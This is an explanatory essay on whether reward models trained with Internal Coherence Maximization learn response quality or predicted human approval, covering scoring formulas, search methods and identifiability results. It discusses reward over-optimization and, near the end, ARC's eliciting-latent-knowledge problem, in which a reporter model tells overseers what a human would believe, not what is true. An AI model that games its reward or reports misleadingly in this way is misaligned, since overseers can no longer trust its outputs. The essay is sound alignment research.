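# Do reward models trained without labels learn output quality or predicted human approval?

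## Reward models and the two things they might learn

A reward model scores a language model's outputs, or picks the better of two, and developers use its scores to train another model. Reward models played a large part in turning text predictors into today's chat assistants. Most learn to predict the choices of human raters who compare pairs of responses. More recently, researchers have built reward models without such ratings. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) describes one built with Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), an algorithm that searches for judgments that are coherent with one another according to a language model. A reward model built this way may have learned which responses are better, or it may have learned which responses people would typically approve of. These two criteria agree on most pairs of responses, so the difference is easy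 to overlook and hard to test.

### From text predictor to assistant

Every chat assistant starts out as a base model, a language model that has been pretrained on text and given no further training. A base model continues whatever text it receives. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base receives the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The continuation begins with George W. Bush, then moves on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, responds to the same words with two clear sentences on Bush and his terms of office. The base model evidently contained the answer but did not present it clearly. The case for doing without human ratings relies on a similar idea. Wen and colleagues hold that base models already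 represent concepts such as truthfulness and helpfulness, so developers need only draw them out.

Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. They first train the model to respond to requests. They then collect preference pairs, which are two responses to the same request, and have raters label the better one. Wen and colleagues print a pair from Alpaca, a public dataset, in which the request is for a sudoku of medium difficulty. One response says the finished puzzle is attached. The other explains that a sudoku has 81 squares and describes how to start filling them in. Neither response, as printed, includes a sudoku, but the rater must still choose one. Lambert notes that the "chosen" response in such data is often not correct, since it only has to be better than the other response.

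From these labels the reward model learns to give each response a number. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley–Terry formula. If response A has score $r_A$ and response B has score $r_B$, the probability that a judge prefers A is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Suppose A scores 2.0 and B scores 0.5, a gap of 1.5. The formula then gives a probability of about 0.82 that the rater chooses A. This probability depends only on the gap, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would give the same result. In training, the penalty on each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. The penalty here is about 0.20 if the rater chose A and about 1.70 if the rater chose B. If the rater chose B, training adjusts the model to narrow or reverse the gap.

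If 70 raters in 100 choose A, the average penalty is lowest when the formula yields exactly 0.7, which takes a gap of about 0.85. A reward model that fits its data perfectly therefore reproduces the split of the vote. The formula contains no term for how good either response is. Lambert also describes reward models that learn from pairs of solutions to a problem, one correct and one incorrect. Trained on those pairs, the same formula and penalty produce a predictor of correctness. What a reward model learns to predict depends on the source of its labels, so once developers remove the human labels, its target is no longer obvious.

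The last step is reinforcement learning. The assistant writes responses, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Lambert calls the score a proxy and warns of over-optimization, in which the assistant gets better at scoring well without getting better at what the score is meant to measure. If the reward model has learned approval, errors that raters tend to miss don't lower the score, and a manner that raters like raises it even when the content is wrong.

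### Why do without human labels

Estimates of what human labels cost vary widely. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) puts a human-labelled example at about $1.30, calculated by dividing an earlier project's crowdworker bill by the number of examples it produced. Examples that language models both wrote and judged cost between one and two cents. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) estimates $0.10 to $0.70 and between ten seconds and five minutes of an annotator's time for each human-labelled pair. Fewer than twenty annotators worked on that project over roughly nine months. Lambert describes a professional labelling contract of about $500,000 as a smaller one.

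If the only problem with human labels is their expense, a developer can have a finished chat model do the judging instead. But that model has usually been trained on human preferences itself, as Wen and colleagues note of commercial models such as GPT-4o, so its judgments may reproduce the raters' habits. A label-free reward model, in the strict sense, is trained without any human judgment of which outputs are better.

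Human labels are also noisy. In a study by Banerjee and colleagues, two co-authors judged the same 50 comparisons on each of two tasks under the same instructions. They agreed on 80% of the comparisons for general helpfulness but only 60% for summaries. Fifty comparisons give only a rough estimate, but the paper also cites 63% agreement among raters of a widely used helpfulness dataset that Anthropic collected in 2022. At these rates, a single label is weak evidence even of what another rater would choose.

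Developers can reduce noise by paying for more votes, but this is less effective when raters cannot judge the work. If raters cannot follow a proof, for example, more votes only give a better estimate of how it seems to people like them. Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, say that people have trouble evaluating complex behaviour in areas where a model surpasses them, and give this as a reason for the growing interest in preferences from AI systems. Wen and colleagues start from the same difficulty.

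The question matters because of this last motive. A reward model that predicted approval would serve developers well if they wanted only a cheaper substitute for the usual ratings, but not if they wanted guidance on tasks that raters cannot judge well, where they hoped to avoid relying on approval.

### A confident wrong answer and a hedged right one

Quality means how well an output does what the task asks, whether or not a rater would notice. Predicted approval means a model's estimate of which output typical human raters would prefer. Suppose someone asks whether 1,001 is a prime number. One response is "Yes. No whole number divides it except 1 and itself." The other is "I may be mistaken, but I think 7 divides it, so probably not." The hedged response has higher quality because it is right: 7 times 143 is 1,001. A rater with a minute to spare would find this out, but one working late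 in a long session might well choose the confident response. If most raters chose it, a reward model that predicts approval should favor it too.

Raters do seem to behave in this way. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) used hidden instructions to make language models write either assertively or cautiously, and asked crowdworkers to mark factual errors. The researchers, acting as the study's "experts", also carefully checked a subset of 300 examples for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed errors overall, and missed more of them in assertive text. Compared with ordinary responses, crowdworkers reported more factual errors in cautious ones, while the researchers found fewer. (Cautious responses tended to be shorter, and so made fewer claims that could be false.) Ratings of overall quality rose with assertiveness, with a correlation of 0.68, although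 the researchers concede that good responses may simply come across as more assertive. Their own error checks are also only an estimate of the truth.

The raters' bias may be against hedging rather than in favor of confidence in general. In the human preference datasets that *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) examines, raters penalized hedging, but words that stress certainty also appear slightly more often in the responses they rejected. A wrong answer stated plainly thus has an advantage over a hedged correct one.

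Reward models show a similar pattern. *One Bias After Another* (2026) compared the scores that reward models gave to right and wrong answers, with and without expressions of uncertainty. Every model scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong answers. When the right answer was hedged, the models' accuracy in scoring it above a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

A reward model that penalises hedging may have learned to track neither output quality nor human approval. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested four reward models, all trained on one large collection of preference data, on responses altered to add features such as jargon or vagueness. The models' preferences differed systematically from people's, and they favoured jargon and vague statements far more than people did. A reward model's bias is evidence that it has learned approval only if raters share that bias to a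 similar degree.

### Whose approval, and after how much thought

"Approval" can mean one rater's vote, which reflects that rater's haste and personal taste. It can also mean the majority vote of several raters, or what raters would say if they had the time and tools to check carefully, for example to find out whether 7 divides 1,001.

In the Alpaca data, each training pair carries one person's label, whereas Wen and colleagues set the labels for their test pairs by majority vote among four people. They treat these majority labels as golden labels, meaning labels that a benchmark counts as correct. The term can mislead because the preference labels only record votes, while they derived the golden labels for school mathematics by checking final answers and the steps of the reasoning.

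Whether a majority vote is more accurate than a single vote depends on the kind of mistakes raters make. If three raters each independently pick the better response 70% of the time, their majority is right about 78% of the time, because their errors tend to cancel. But in a pair like the one about 1,001, the wrong answer's confident manner might leave each rater with only a 40% chance of choosing correctly. The majority is then right about 35% of the time, which is worse than a single rater, because each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. So a reward model that predicts the majority better than single votes do has filtered out raters' random errors, but may still have all the errors they share.

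When raters check answers carefully, their approval comes much closer to matching quality, at least where checking is possible. If "approval" meant only what fully informed raters would say, it would differ little from quality except on tasks that raters can't judge however long they take. The distinction therefore matters mostly for the votes that typical raters actually cast, and how well those votes match quality depends on who the raters are. *Search Arena* (2025) analyses the choices of people who compared answers with web citations. Citations that supported the claim beside them made an answer more popular, with a coefficient of 0.29 in the statistical model, but irrelevant citations did nearly as well, at 0.27, so approval there mostly reflects whether an answer has citations at all. Users of *SciArena* (2025), a platform for comparing answers based on scientific literature, clearly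 preferred citations that were relevant and correctly attributed, which makes their approval a fair guide to whether the citations are sound.

For some requests, it is doubtful that quality has any standard independent of people. Lambert asked two chat models for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish and then asked which poem was better. He contrasts this with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer whatever anyone prefers. The better poem may just be the one readers like more, perhaps after some reflection. If so, a reward model that predicts readers' considered preferences has learned all there is to learn about quality. The distinction between quality and approval is sharpest where somebody can check correctness without asking what people prefer, as in arithmetic, code that either runs or fails, and claims of fact. Many ordinary requests mix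 matters of fact, such as whether a response contains a sudoku, with matters of taste, such as whether its tone is agreeable.

### When a result can tell the two apart

A small study in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) shows how much the targets can overlap. Annotators compared pairs of conversations that ended in different answers, and a language model separately scored the answers for correctness. The annotators had a preference in 57 comparisons. They preferred the answer with the higher correctness score in 41 of them (72%) and the answer with the lower score in the other 16.

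Imagine testing a new reward model on those 57 pairs and finding that it agrees with the human votes on 72% of them. A reward model that tracked the correctness scores perfectly would get exactly this result. So would one that aimed at the votes and made 16 mistakes at random. The 41 pairs on which votes and scores coincide cannot reveal which target a model aims at, however many such pairs one adds, because a choice that is right by one standard there is right by the other too. They show only how often the model misses. On each of the other 16, a model has to side either with the voters or with the scores. The tracker of correctness would side with the voters on none of them, and the imperfect tracker of votes on eleven or twelve. (Some of the 16 may be mistakes by the language model that did the scoring, which is why an independent answer key makes for a better test.)

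The result of an experiment on a label-free reward model is evidence of whether the model learned quality or predicted approval only if the two targets give different labels on the data used. This applies even when the reported accuracy is high.

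## How a model labels its own preference data

ICM labels unlabeled preference pairs using only a base model's predictions. Wen and colleagues then train a reward model on these labels as if human raters had supplied them. They published the method in June 2025 and later revised their paper to add a variant for longer examples and larger datasets.

### From pairs to true-or-false claims

The base model labels a comparison by continuing a prompt with "True" or "False". The prompt contains the request, both responses, and a claim that one response is more helpful and harmless than the other. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) use similar prompts that end with "I think this claim is". Their truth score is the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False", so a positive score means that "True" is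 the more likely continuation.

Each preference pair gives the model two claims to judge, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A". Llama base models did no better than guessing on Alpaca with zero-shot prompts, which contain only the claim to be judged. Few-shot prompts put labelled examples before the claim to show the model what kind of judgment the task involves. ICM always uses few-shot prompts, and because it has no correct labels, it uses examples that the model itself has labelled.

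### Scoring a set of labels

ICM gives every candidate set of labels a score with two parts. The first is mutual predictability, which measures how well the model predicts each label from all the others:

$$P_\theta(D) = \sum_{i} \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\ D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

Here $D$ is the set of labelled examples, $x_i$ is one claim together with its request and responses, $y_i$ is its current label, and $\theta$ is the base model. To compute one term, ICM puts all the other labelled examples into a prompt, adds $x_i$ at the end, and reads off the probability the model gives $y_i$. The logarithm of this probability is zero when the model is certain of the label and becomes more negative as the probability falls. *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a summary of the work by Wen, Ankner and colleagues, explains that scoring labels this way encourages them all to reflect one concept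 that is coherent according to the model.

The second part counts contradictions. Let $c$ equal 1 when the labels on two claims are compatible and 0 when they are not. The count is then

$$I(D) = \sum_{i<j} \big(1 - c(x_i, y_i, x_j, y_j)\big)$$

For preference data the only rule is asymmetry: "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be true. The full score is

$$U(D) = \alpha \, P_\theta(D) - I(D)$$

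where $\alpha$ sets the weight of predictability against contradictions.

An example with four claims about harmlessness shows how the parts interact. One person asks which cleaning products to combine. Response A warns against mixing bleach with ammonia, and response B recommends it. Another person asks about aspirin for a feverish toddler. Response C advises against it and suggests calling a doctor, while response D gives an adult dose. The four claims are that A is more harmless than B, B than A, C than D, and D than C. The probabilities below are invented, and $\alpha$ is 1 to keep the arithmetic simple.

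| Labels on the four claims, in order | Probability of each label given the other three | $P_\theta(D)$ | Contradictions | $U(D)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False | 0.90 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 |
| False, True, False, True | 0.60 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 |
| True, False, False, True | 0.30 | −4.82 | 0 | −4.82 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.95 | −0.21 | 2 | −2.21 |

The first set scores highest. In the third, the preferred answers are the safe one about bleach and the dangerous one about aspirin, so the labels on one pair are unlikely given those on the other. The second set is wrong on every pair, but its labels are consistent because they always mark the dangerous response as the better one. It scores lower than the first only because the claims contain the word "harmless" and the model has learned something about what that word means. If the claims said "more blick" instead, the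 wording would give the first set no such advantage.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), a theoretical paper, compares mutual predictability with the joint probability of a whole set of labels. It writes the log of the joint probability as a similar sum, except that the model predicts each label only from the labels before it. If two labels completely determine each other and nothing favours either of the two possible sets, each set has a joint probability of one half, because the first label is equally likely to take either value. Mutual predictability gives both sets zero, the highest possible score, because each label is certain once the other is known. It doesn't penalise an arbitrary choice if everything else fits that choice. With many loosely related examples, the two measures are close, because the model soon learns most of what it can from the examples about any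 one label.

### What coherent labels add

The coherence of ICM labels seems to help models in ways that accuracy alone doesn't explain. Wen and colleagues randomly flipped some correct labels so that the set was only as accurate as the ICM labels. Llama models given the ICM labels as examples always did substantially better on new cases than models given the labels with random errors. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) repeats the comparison on four other datasets, matching accuracy to within half a percentage point. ICM labels did better on all four, by about eight points on two benchmarks built from opinion surveys. On one of those two, the labels with random errors gave no improvement over a zero-shot prompt.

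Random mistakes make any pattern in the labels harder to learn. ICM's mistakes probably follow a pattern the model already uses. Wen and colleagues suspect as much when they describe their labels as closer to the model's own understanding of the task. A reward model trained on such labels can easily learn that pattern, including the parts that are wrong. The survey results also show that the pattern need not concern correctness, since ICM found useful labels on those benchmarks too, where a "right" label is one that matches people's recorded opinions.

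### Why identical labels are a danger

The last set in the table, which labels every claim "True", has the best predictability. If a prompt contains a hundred examples all marked "True", the model will predict "True" for the next one, whatever the claim. Each logarithm is then close to zero, and so is the sum. Such a set contains no information about the responses. Joint probability would not help much either, because only the first few labels would be hard to predict.

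The asymmetry rule penalizes labeling every comparison True, because those labels contradict each other once for every preference pair. When Wen and colleagues removed logical consistency, the labels on Alpaca almost always collapsed into a single value. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, the collapse was rare and results became only moderately worse. They also report that the best runs often remain about as good without consistency, but that results vary more from run to run. The rule is therefore essential in practice for preference data, although it doesn't indicate which response in a pair is better.

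The penalty alone may not be enough. Wen and colleagues start with $\alpha$ at 50, and at that weight a single contradiction lowers the score only as much as a drop of 0.02 in the predictability sum. With the invented numbers above, the all-True set would score −12.3, higher than the sensible set at −21.1. ICM therefore also repairs contradictions directly while it searches.

### The search

There are about $10^{30}$ ways to label a hundred preference pairs that obey the asymmetry rule and have one true claim in each pair, far too many to score. ICM searches for a good set of labels with a method modelled on simulated annealing, a standard search technique that accepts some changes for the worse early on to avoid getting stuck.

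1. ICM picks about eight examples and labels them at random.
2. It picks another example and gives it the label that the model finds most probable in light of the current labels.
3. If the new label contradicts an existing one, ICM considers the consistent ways to label the claims involved and keeps the one with the highest score.
4. It compares the score $U$ of the new set with that of the old. If the score has risen, the new set stands. If it has fallen by an amount $d$, the new set still stands with probability $e^{-d/T}$, where $T$ is the "temperature".
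5. It lowers the temperature and returns to the second step.

The temperature starts at 10 and can fall as low as 0.01. A change that lowers the score by 5 points has about a 61% chance of acceptance at a temperature of 10, but less than 1% at a temperature of 1. Early in the search, ICM can therefore leave a poor set of labels by passing through a worse one, but later it rarely accepts a change that isn't an improvement. A large $\alpha$ usually gives better labels but makes ICM reject many proposed changes, so Wen and colleagues sometimes lower it to 20 or 30. They choose the value based on the speed of the search and don't check the labels against validation data.

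The search starts from random labels, and later steps can correct a few bad ones once enough other labels contradict them. When the researchers made every starting label wrong in a test on TruthfulQA, accuracy fell only moderately. The test varied only the starting labels, so it could not reveal a limit to this robustness. If the model has a strong but mistaken idea of the task, the search will tend towards that idea from any start.

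ICM is also slow. In each iteration, the model must process a separate prompt for every example labelled so far, as Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques*. Wen and colleagues report an average of about two iterations per example on Alpaca, so the total work grows with the square of the number of examples. Labelling 256 examples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model took Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues hours on four H200 processors.

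### Fine-tuning in place of long prompts

A second difficulty with few-shot prompts is that all the labelled examples have to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text it can process at once. One example in the data that companies use to train assistants can run to thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words). The revised paper by Wen and colleagues replaces the long prompt with fine-tuning, which adjusts the model itself through further training on the labelled examples.

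Measuring mutual predictability exactly in this way would require fine-tuning a separate model for every example, each time leaving that example out. The scalable variant leaves out a group at a time. It first has the base model label everything, removes the contradictions, and divides the data at random into several parts, called folds. For each fold, it fine-tunes a model on all the other folds and uses that model to relabel the fold it left out. It then merges the relabeled folds, trains the model on the result and starts another round. With 5,000 preference pairs, a size that Wen and colleagues use, ten folds would mean ten fine-tuning runs per round instead of thousands.

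The two claims about a pair always stay in the same fold. Otherwise, a model could learn during fine-tuning that "B is better than A" is false and infer the opposite claim without comparing the responses. The variant also has a simpler repair step: among claims that constrain one another, it keeps the label with the highest probability and changes the rest to fit. If the model gives "A is better than B" a 0.8 probability of being true and "B is better than A" a 0.6 probability, the first stays "True" and the second becomes "False".

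This variant drops the test for accepting a change. Each round's labels replace the previous ones even if the overall score has fallen, and only relabelling each fold with a model trained on the others pushes the labels towards mutual predictability. The search is considerably looser than the original but suits large datasets.

### Bootstrapped few-shot labelling

Shrivastava and colleagues asked which parts of ICM make it effective, and built simpler procedures from those parts. The most effective procedure enforced consistency and used bootstrapped few-shot labelling, where the model's predictions from one round serve as the examples in the next round's prompts.

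The model first makes zero-shot predictions on a random subset of the training data. For each preference pair, the claim with the higher truth score is labelled "True" and the opposite claim is labelled "False". Suppose "A is better than B" scores 1.2 and "B is better than A" scores 0.5. Both would count as true if judged separately, but comparing them leaves only the first labelled "True", so a general bias towards the word "True" no longer affects the result. The researchers then draw eight of these labelled claims, four "True" and four "False", and use them as examples to label a fresh subset. They enforce consistency again and put the new labels into longer prompts. These final prompts have 128 examples if the aim is to label test cases directly, or 32 if the aim is to fine-tune a model on the resulting predictions.

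Two rounds were enough, and more rounds or longer final prompts added a point or two at most. The procedure has no search, no temperature and no explicit score for the set as a whole. Its prompts always contain as many false claims as true ones, so they never contain the uniform run of answers that leads to collapse. With prompts of up to 128 examples, it labelled 1,000 examples in about 40 minutes, while ICM needed hours to label 256 from the same data. Canavan and colleagues, several of whom also co-wrote the paper on this procedure, report that its labels are about as accurate as ICM's.

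The success of the simpler method casts doubt on Wen and colleagues' explanation of why their own method works. They regard mutual predictability as the most important term in the score, but Shrivastava and colleagues left it out and concluded that bootstrapping and consistency contribute most. Someone who wrote an online post about Wen and colleagues' paper also later added that follow-up work had made them more sceptical about mutual predictability. The two views are closer than they seem, because a model that labels new examples in the light of old ones tends to choose labels that fit the old ones. Bootstrapping therefore raises mutual predictability without measuring it. The experiments are stronger evidence against the need for an elaborate search than against the importance of coherence.

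Shrivastava and colleagues also tried a version that passes on only the most confident predictions, on the theory that ICM succeeds by labelling easy cases first. After one round this helped on TruthfulQA and made little difference on Alpaca. Over several rounds it did about as well as ordinary bootstrapping.

### Where people still shape the labels

Even in a label-free procedure, people decide much of what the labels mean, starting with how they word the task. The prompt asks which response is "more helpful and harmless", and the harmlessness example shows that a single word can matter a lot. In a comment on the post about the paper, someone replicating ICM called such words "semantic anchors" and thought that they and the consistency rule mattered more than mutual predictability. Wen and colleagues say that the algorithm gives limited control over the resulting model's behaviour and that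 people still need to write a task description or constitution (a list of principles for an assistant to follow). They suggest using ICM to label which response follows a given constitution more closely, with people checking that the model interprets it as they intended.

The prompt's wording has less influence on the labels than one might hope. Canavan and colleagues asked whether political statements were factually correct, but most of the methods they tested, including bootstrapped few-shot labelling, still sorted the statements mainly by political leaning. The phrase "more helpful and harmless" is also ambiguous, because it could mean what helps the user or what people tend to rate as helpful. Small details of layout also affect the labels. Shrivastava and colleagues found that the original prompts ended with a stray space, after which Llama models usually predict a number, and that removing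 the space improved predictions.

People also choose the examples. For their commercial-scale experiment, Wen and colleagues used a dataset that Anthropic had used to train its public Claude models. They set aside the human labels, but the company had still selected the requests and the pairs of responses. A model can only sort responses by differences that occur in the data. If the better response in nearly every pair is also the more polished one, labels based on polish will be about as coherent as labels based on quality. People also cannot supply a concept that the model does not readily use just by choosing examples. Wen and colleagues give the example of someone who privately likes poems about the sun, a preference that ICM would have no way to discover.

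The consistency rule is a third human contribution. For preference pairs it contributes little, since it only rules out each response being better than the other. For TruthfulQA, Wen and colleagues describe the rule as forbidding two different answers to one question from both being correct. According to Shrivastava and colleagues, the rule in use relied on the true labels, because it required answers that are both wrong to receive the same label. In their example, the question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and the wrong answers include London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg. If the model is sure that one of these is wrong, the rule makes it label the others wrong too. The method's results on TruthfulQA therefore depend partly on the answer key, whereas the rule for Alpaca's preference pairs gives no information about which response people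 chose.

The largest human contribution is the base model's training text. People wrote most of it, and it includes reviews, arguments, corrections and advice, along with errors many people share. A model can learn from this text what makes an answer correct and also what kind of answer people praise. Shrivastava and colleagues warn that simple unsupervised techniques may fail where a mistaken human belief is both consistent and salient, meaning that the model readily uses it to sort examples.

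Llama's training text might also have included the benchmarks. Wen and colleagues could not inspect it, but they argue that the models' near-chance zero-shot results make contamination less of a worry. That argument is weak for Alpaca, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that a single example with a random label brought a model within one percentage point of its performance with correctly labelled prompts. A model that does badly without examples may only have failed to recognise the task. Wen and colleagues have a stronger case for their commercial-scale data, which they say was not in the base model's training text. Even without a particular set of human ratings, though, the rest of the text still conveys what people tend to approve of.

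## Why coherence alone may not choose between quality and approval

A base model that has learned both what makes an answer good and what people tend to approve of could sort the same preference pairs by either pattern. No term in ICM's score refers to quality, so whether a label-free reward model learns quality or approval may depend on which pattern the base model can predict more easily.

### Two sets of labels without a contradiction

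Labels that follow quality obey the asymmetry rule, and so do labels that follow predicted approval or any other criterion that picks one response from every pair, such as "the longer response is better" or "the response that comes first alphabetically is better".

Wen and colleagues acknowledge this problem in discussing Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), an earlier method that searches a model's activations for a direction along which contradictory claims get opposite answers. They accept the criticism that such methods often miss what a model knows, because many other prominent features also satisfy the consistency rules. Their remedy is mutual predictability, so for preference pairs it alone has to rank all the labellings that satisfy the consistency rule.

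Suppose ICM has 100 preference pairs to label, and quality and predicted approval agree on 80 and differ on 20. The 20 disputed pairs might all resemble the one about 1,001, with a confident wrong answer beside a hedged right one. Suppose the base model, given all the other labels, assigns each label a typical probability of 0.80 if the labels follow quality and 0.85 if they follow approval. ("Typical" means the geometric mean, the single probability that would give the same total log probability if every label had it.) Counting one label per pair, the results are as follows.

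| Labels follow | Typical probability | $P_\theta(D)$ | Contradictions | $U(D)$ with $\alpha = 50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.80 | 100 ln 0.80 = −22.31 | 0 | −1,116 |
| Predicted approval | 0.85 | 100 ln 0.85 = −16.25 | 0 | −813 |

The approval labels lead by about 6.1 nats (the unit of natural logarithms), or about 303 points of $U$. A different $\alpha$ would make this lead larger or smaller but couldn't reverse it, because there are no contradictions to offset the difference in predictability. These probabilities are invented, and if they were swapped, the quality labels would win by the same margin. So the example shows how approval could win but gives no reason to expect it to.

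The gap between 0.80 and 0.85 could come entirely from the disputed pairs. If the 80 shared labels have a typical probability of 0.85 in both sets, a typical probability of about 0.63 for the other 20 quality labels would bring the overall figure down to 0.80. The model would then still give most of those 20 labels a probability above 0.5. If ICM's search reached the quality labels, it would therefore leave most of them unchanged. It would leave the approval labels unchanged too, so it might settle on either set. But a researcher who ran the search several times and kept the highest-scoring result, which is normally sensible, would keep the approval labels.

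### What people's choices can reveal

Researchers who try to infer people's goals from their behaviour met a similar problem earlier. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) model a person as a reward function $R$, which represents what the person wants, and a "planner" $p$, which turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy $\pi$, meaning what the person does in each situation, so every pair of $p$ and $R$ with $p(R) = \pi$ fits the observations.

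Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy $\pi$ and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to $\pi$. The proof is trivial, since one can always choose a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward function is. Watching a person for longer doesn't help identify their reward function, because the result holds even if the observer knows their policy perfectly.

A rater might usually pick correct answers but pick the confident wrong answer about 1,001. The rater may want correct answers and sometimes mistake confidence for knowledge. The rater may instead want whichever answers he or she picks, and never make a mistake. Or the rater may want wrong answers and be very bad at choosing them. The third explanation is absurd, but it predicts the same votes as the first.

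Choosing the simplest explanation is not enough to identify the right one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. By this measure, some useless explanations are about as simple as possible. One is that a person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way, and another is that the person wants only to do exactly what he or she does. Reversing both the wants and the planner takes little more than two minus signs, so a sensible explanation and its reverse are also about equally simple. These results hold for any "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which such basic operations are short.

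They also conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the useless ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is. In the experiments they cite, for example, irrelevant numbers changed what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that behaviour alone cannot supply them.

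Unlike this observer, ICM has no rater's choices in its data. The result is still a warning, because labels score well on mutual predictability when the model can infer the rule behind them from the other labels, which resembles a preference for simple patterns. However, Kolmogorov complexity is neutral about human affairs, whereas a base model is trained on text full of people calling one another mistaken. Armstrong and Mindermann note that such judgments often agree, and infer that people must share normative assumptions. A base model may well have absorbed those assumptions. In addition, their theorem is about what people want, and a model that can divide 1,001 by 7 can identify the right answer without interpreting anyone's wants.

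The mirror image is a practical problem for CCS because its training objective doesn't determine which direction means "true". Wen and colleagues therefore tried both directions and reported the higher accuracy as CCS's result. ICM relies on the wording of the prompt to choose between a set of labels and its mirror image.

### What unlimited votes would settle

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) work out what would remain uncertain even if an observer knew how people turn their wants into choices. They treat two reward functions as indistinguishable when both would produce the same data, no matter how much data was collected. The uncertainty is harmless if every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result when it is used.

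When people compare whole courses of behaviour and choose according to the Bradley–Terry formula, Skalse and colleagues' theorem implies that unlimited comparisons determine the total score of every possible course of behaviour, apart from a constant added to all of them. Adding a constant does not change the differences between scores, which is why 102.0 and 100.5 were equivalent to 2.0 and 0.5. The comparisons do not determine the reward in situations that can never arise in the setting where people made them. If a developer uses the reward model in a very different setting, its scores there depend mostly on how the learning algorithm generalises.

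Votes show how far apart two responses score only if raters sometimes choose the lower-scoring one. If 82% of raters choose A, the formula gives a gap of 1.5, but if every rater always chose the higher-scoring response, the votes would show only the order. ICM's labels resemble the second case, since each claim gets a single "True" or "False".

These results assume that people really do choose by the formula in the analysis. Skalse and colleagues say that this is unlikely to hold perfectly, and they leave a formal study of the mismatch to future work. For the choice between quality and approval, the mismatch is the whole problem. Suppose a response's appeal to raters is $r = q + b$, where $q$ is its quality and $b$ is a bias that raters share, such as a liking for confident prose. The probability that a rater prefers A is then

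$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(q_A - q_B) + (b_A - b_B)]}}$$

The votes depend only on the sum of $q$ and $b$, so enough votes can determine $r$ up to a constant, but not how much of it is quality. If 60% of raters choose the confident answer about 1,001, the formula gives that answer a lead of about 0.4. The hedged answer could be better by 1.0, with a bias of 1.4 against it. The two could be equally good, with a bias of 0.4 toward the confident answer. Or the confident answer could be better by 0.4, with no bias. An analyst who assumes that raters have no shared bias will accept the last explanation, and if it is wrong, more votes will not correct it.

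Another kind of evidence could distinguish quality from approval. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the uncertainty when each source settles something the other leaves open. An answer key helps in this way because it fixes the sign of $q_A - q_B$ on some pairs without any votes. ICM uses neither votes nor an answer key for preference data, so it has to rely on the base model's knowledge to separate quality from bias.

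### Reporting what is true and simulating a judge

A model might have that knowledge and still base its labels on what a person would think. In 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published a report on this possibility. It uses the term "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK) for getting a model to report what it knows, even when people can't check it. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

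In ARC's main example, one model predicts what a camera pointed at a diamond will show. A second model, the reporter, reads the first model's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The reporter could answer in two ways. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which announces a contest for solutions, describes "direct translation" as a mapping from the AI's picture of the world to the human's. A "human simulator" translates only the observations and fills in everything else as a person looking at them would.

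ARC's *ELK prize results* describes a case where the human simulator and the direct translator disagree about whether a diamond is still there. A thief takes the diamond and hacks the camera so that the picture looks normal. The human simulator answers "yes", because a person watching the video would think so, and the direct translator answers "no". If nobody has touched the diamond or the camera, both answer "yes".

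A reward model that labels by quality resembles the direct translator, and one that labels by predicted approval resembles the human simulator. Checking the simulator's answers for coherence would not distinguish it from the translator, because a world in which the diamond is safe and the camera works is coherent. A rater's mistaken view of a long proof can be just as coherent.

The contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to those that overcame every counterexample it had listed so far. Even for the winning ideas, ARC could describe some further way to fail. Three of its counterexamples show how hard it is to rule out a simulator by general properties of its answers:

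- Some entrants wanted to reward reporters whose answers vary more, since the simulator gives the same answer whether or not someone has hacked the camera. ARC replied that a reporter could use the first model's internal state as a source of random numbers and vary its answers that way.
- Others wanted to detect a simulator by testing whether its inner workings help to predict what people believe. ARC replied that training might produce a scrambled simulator that is useless for that purpose.
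- A third idea was to penalise abrupt changes of answer. If a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera faster and faster, at some point it goes up between two frames and the simulator's answer flips, although almost nothing in the room is different. ARC replied that the first model's internal state might not change smoothly either.

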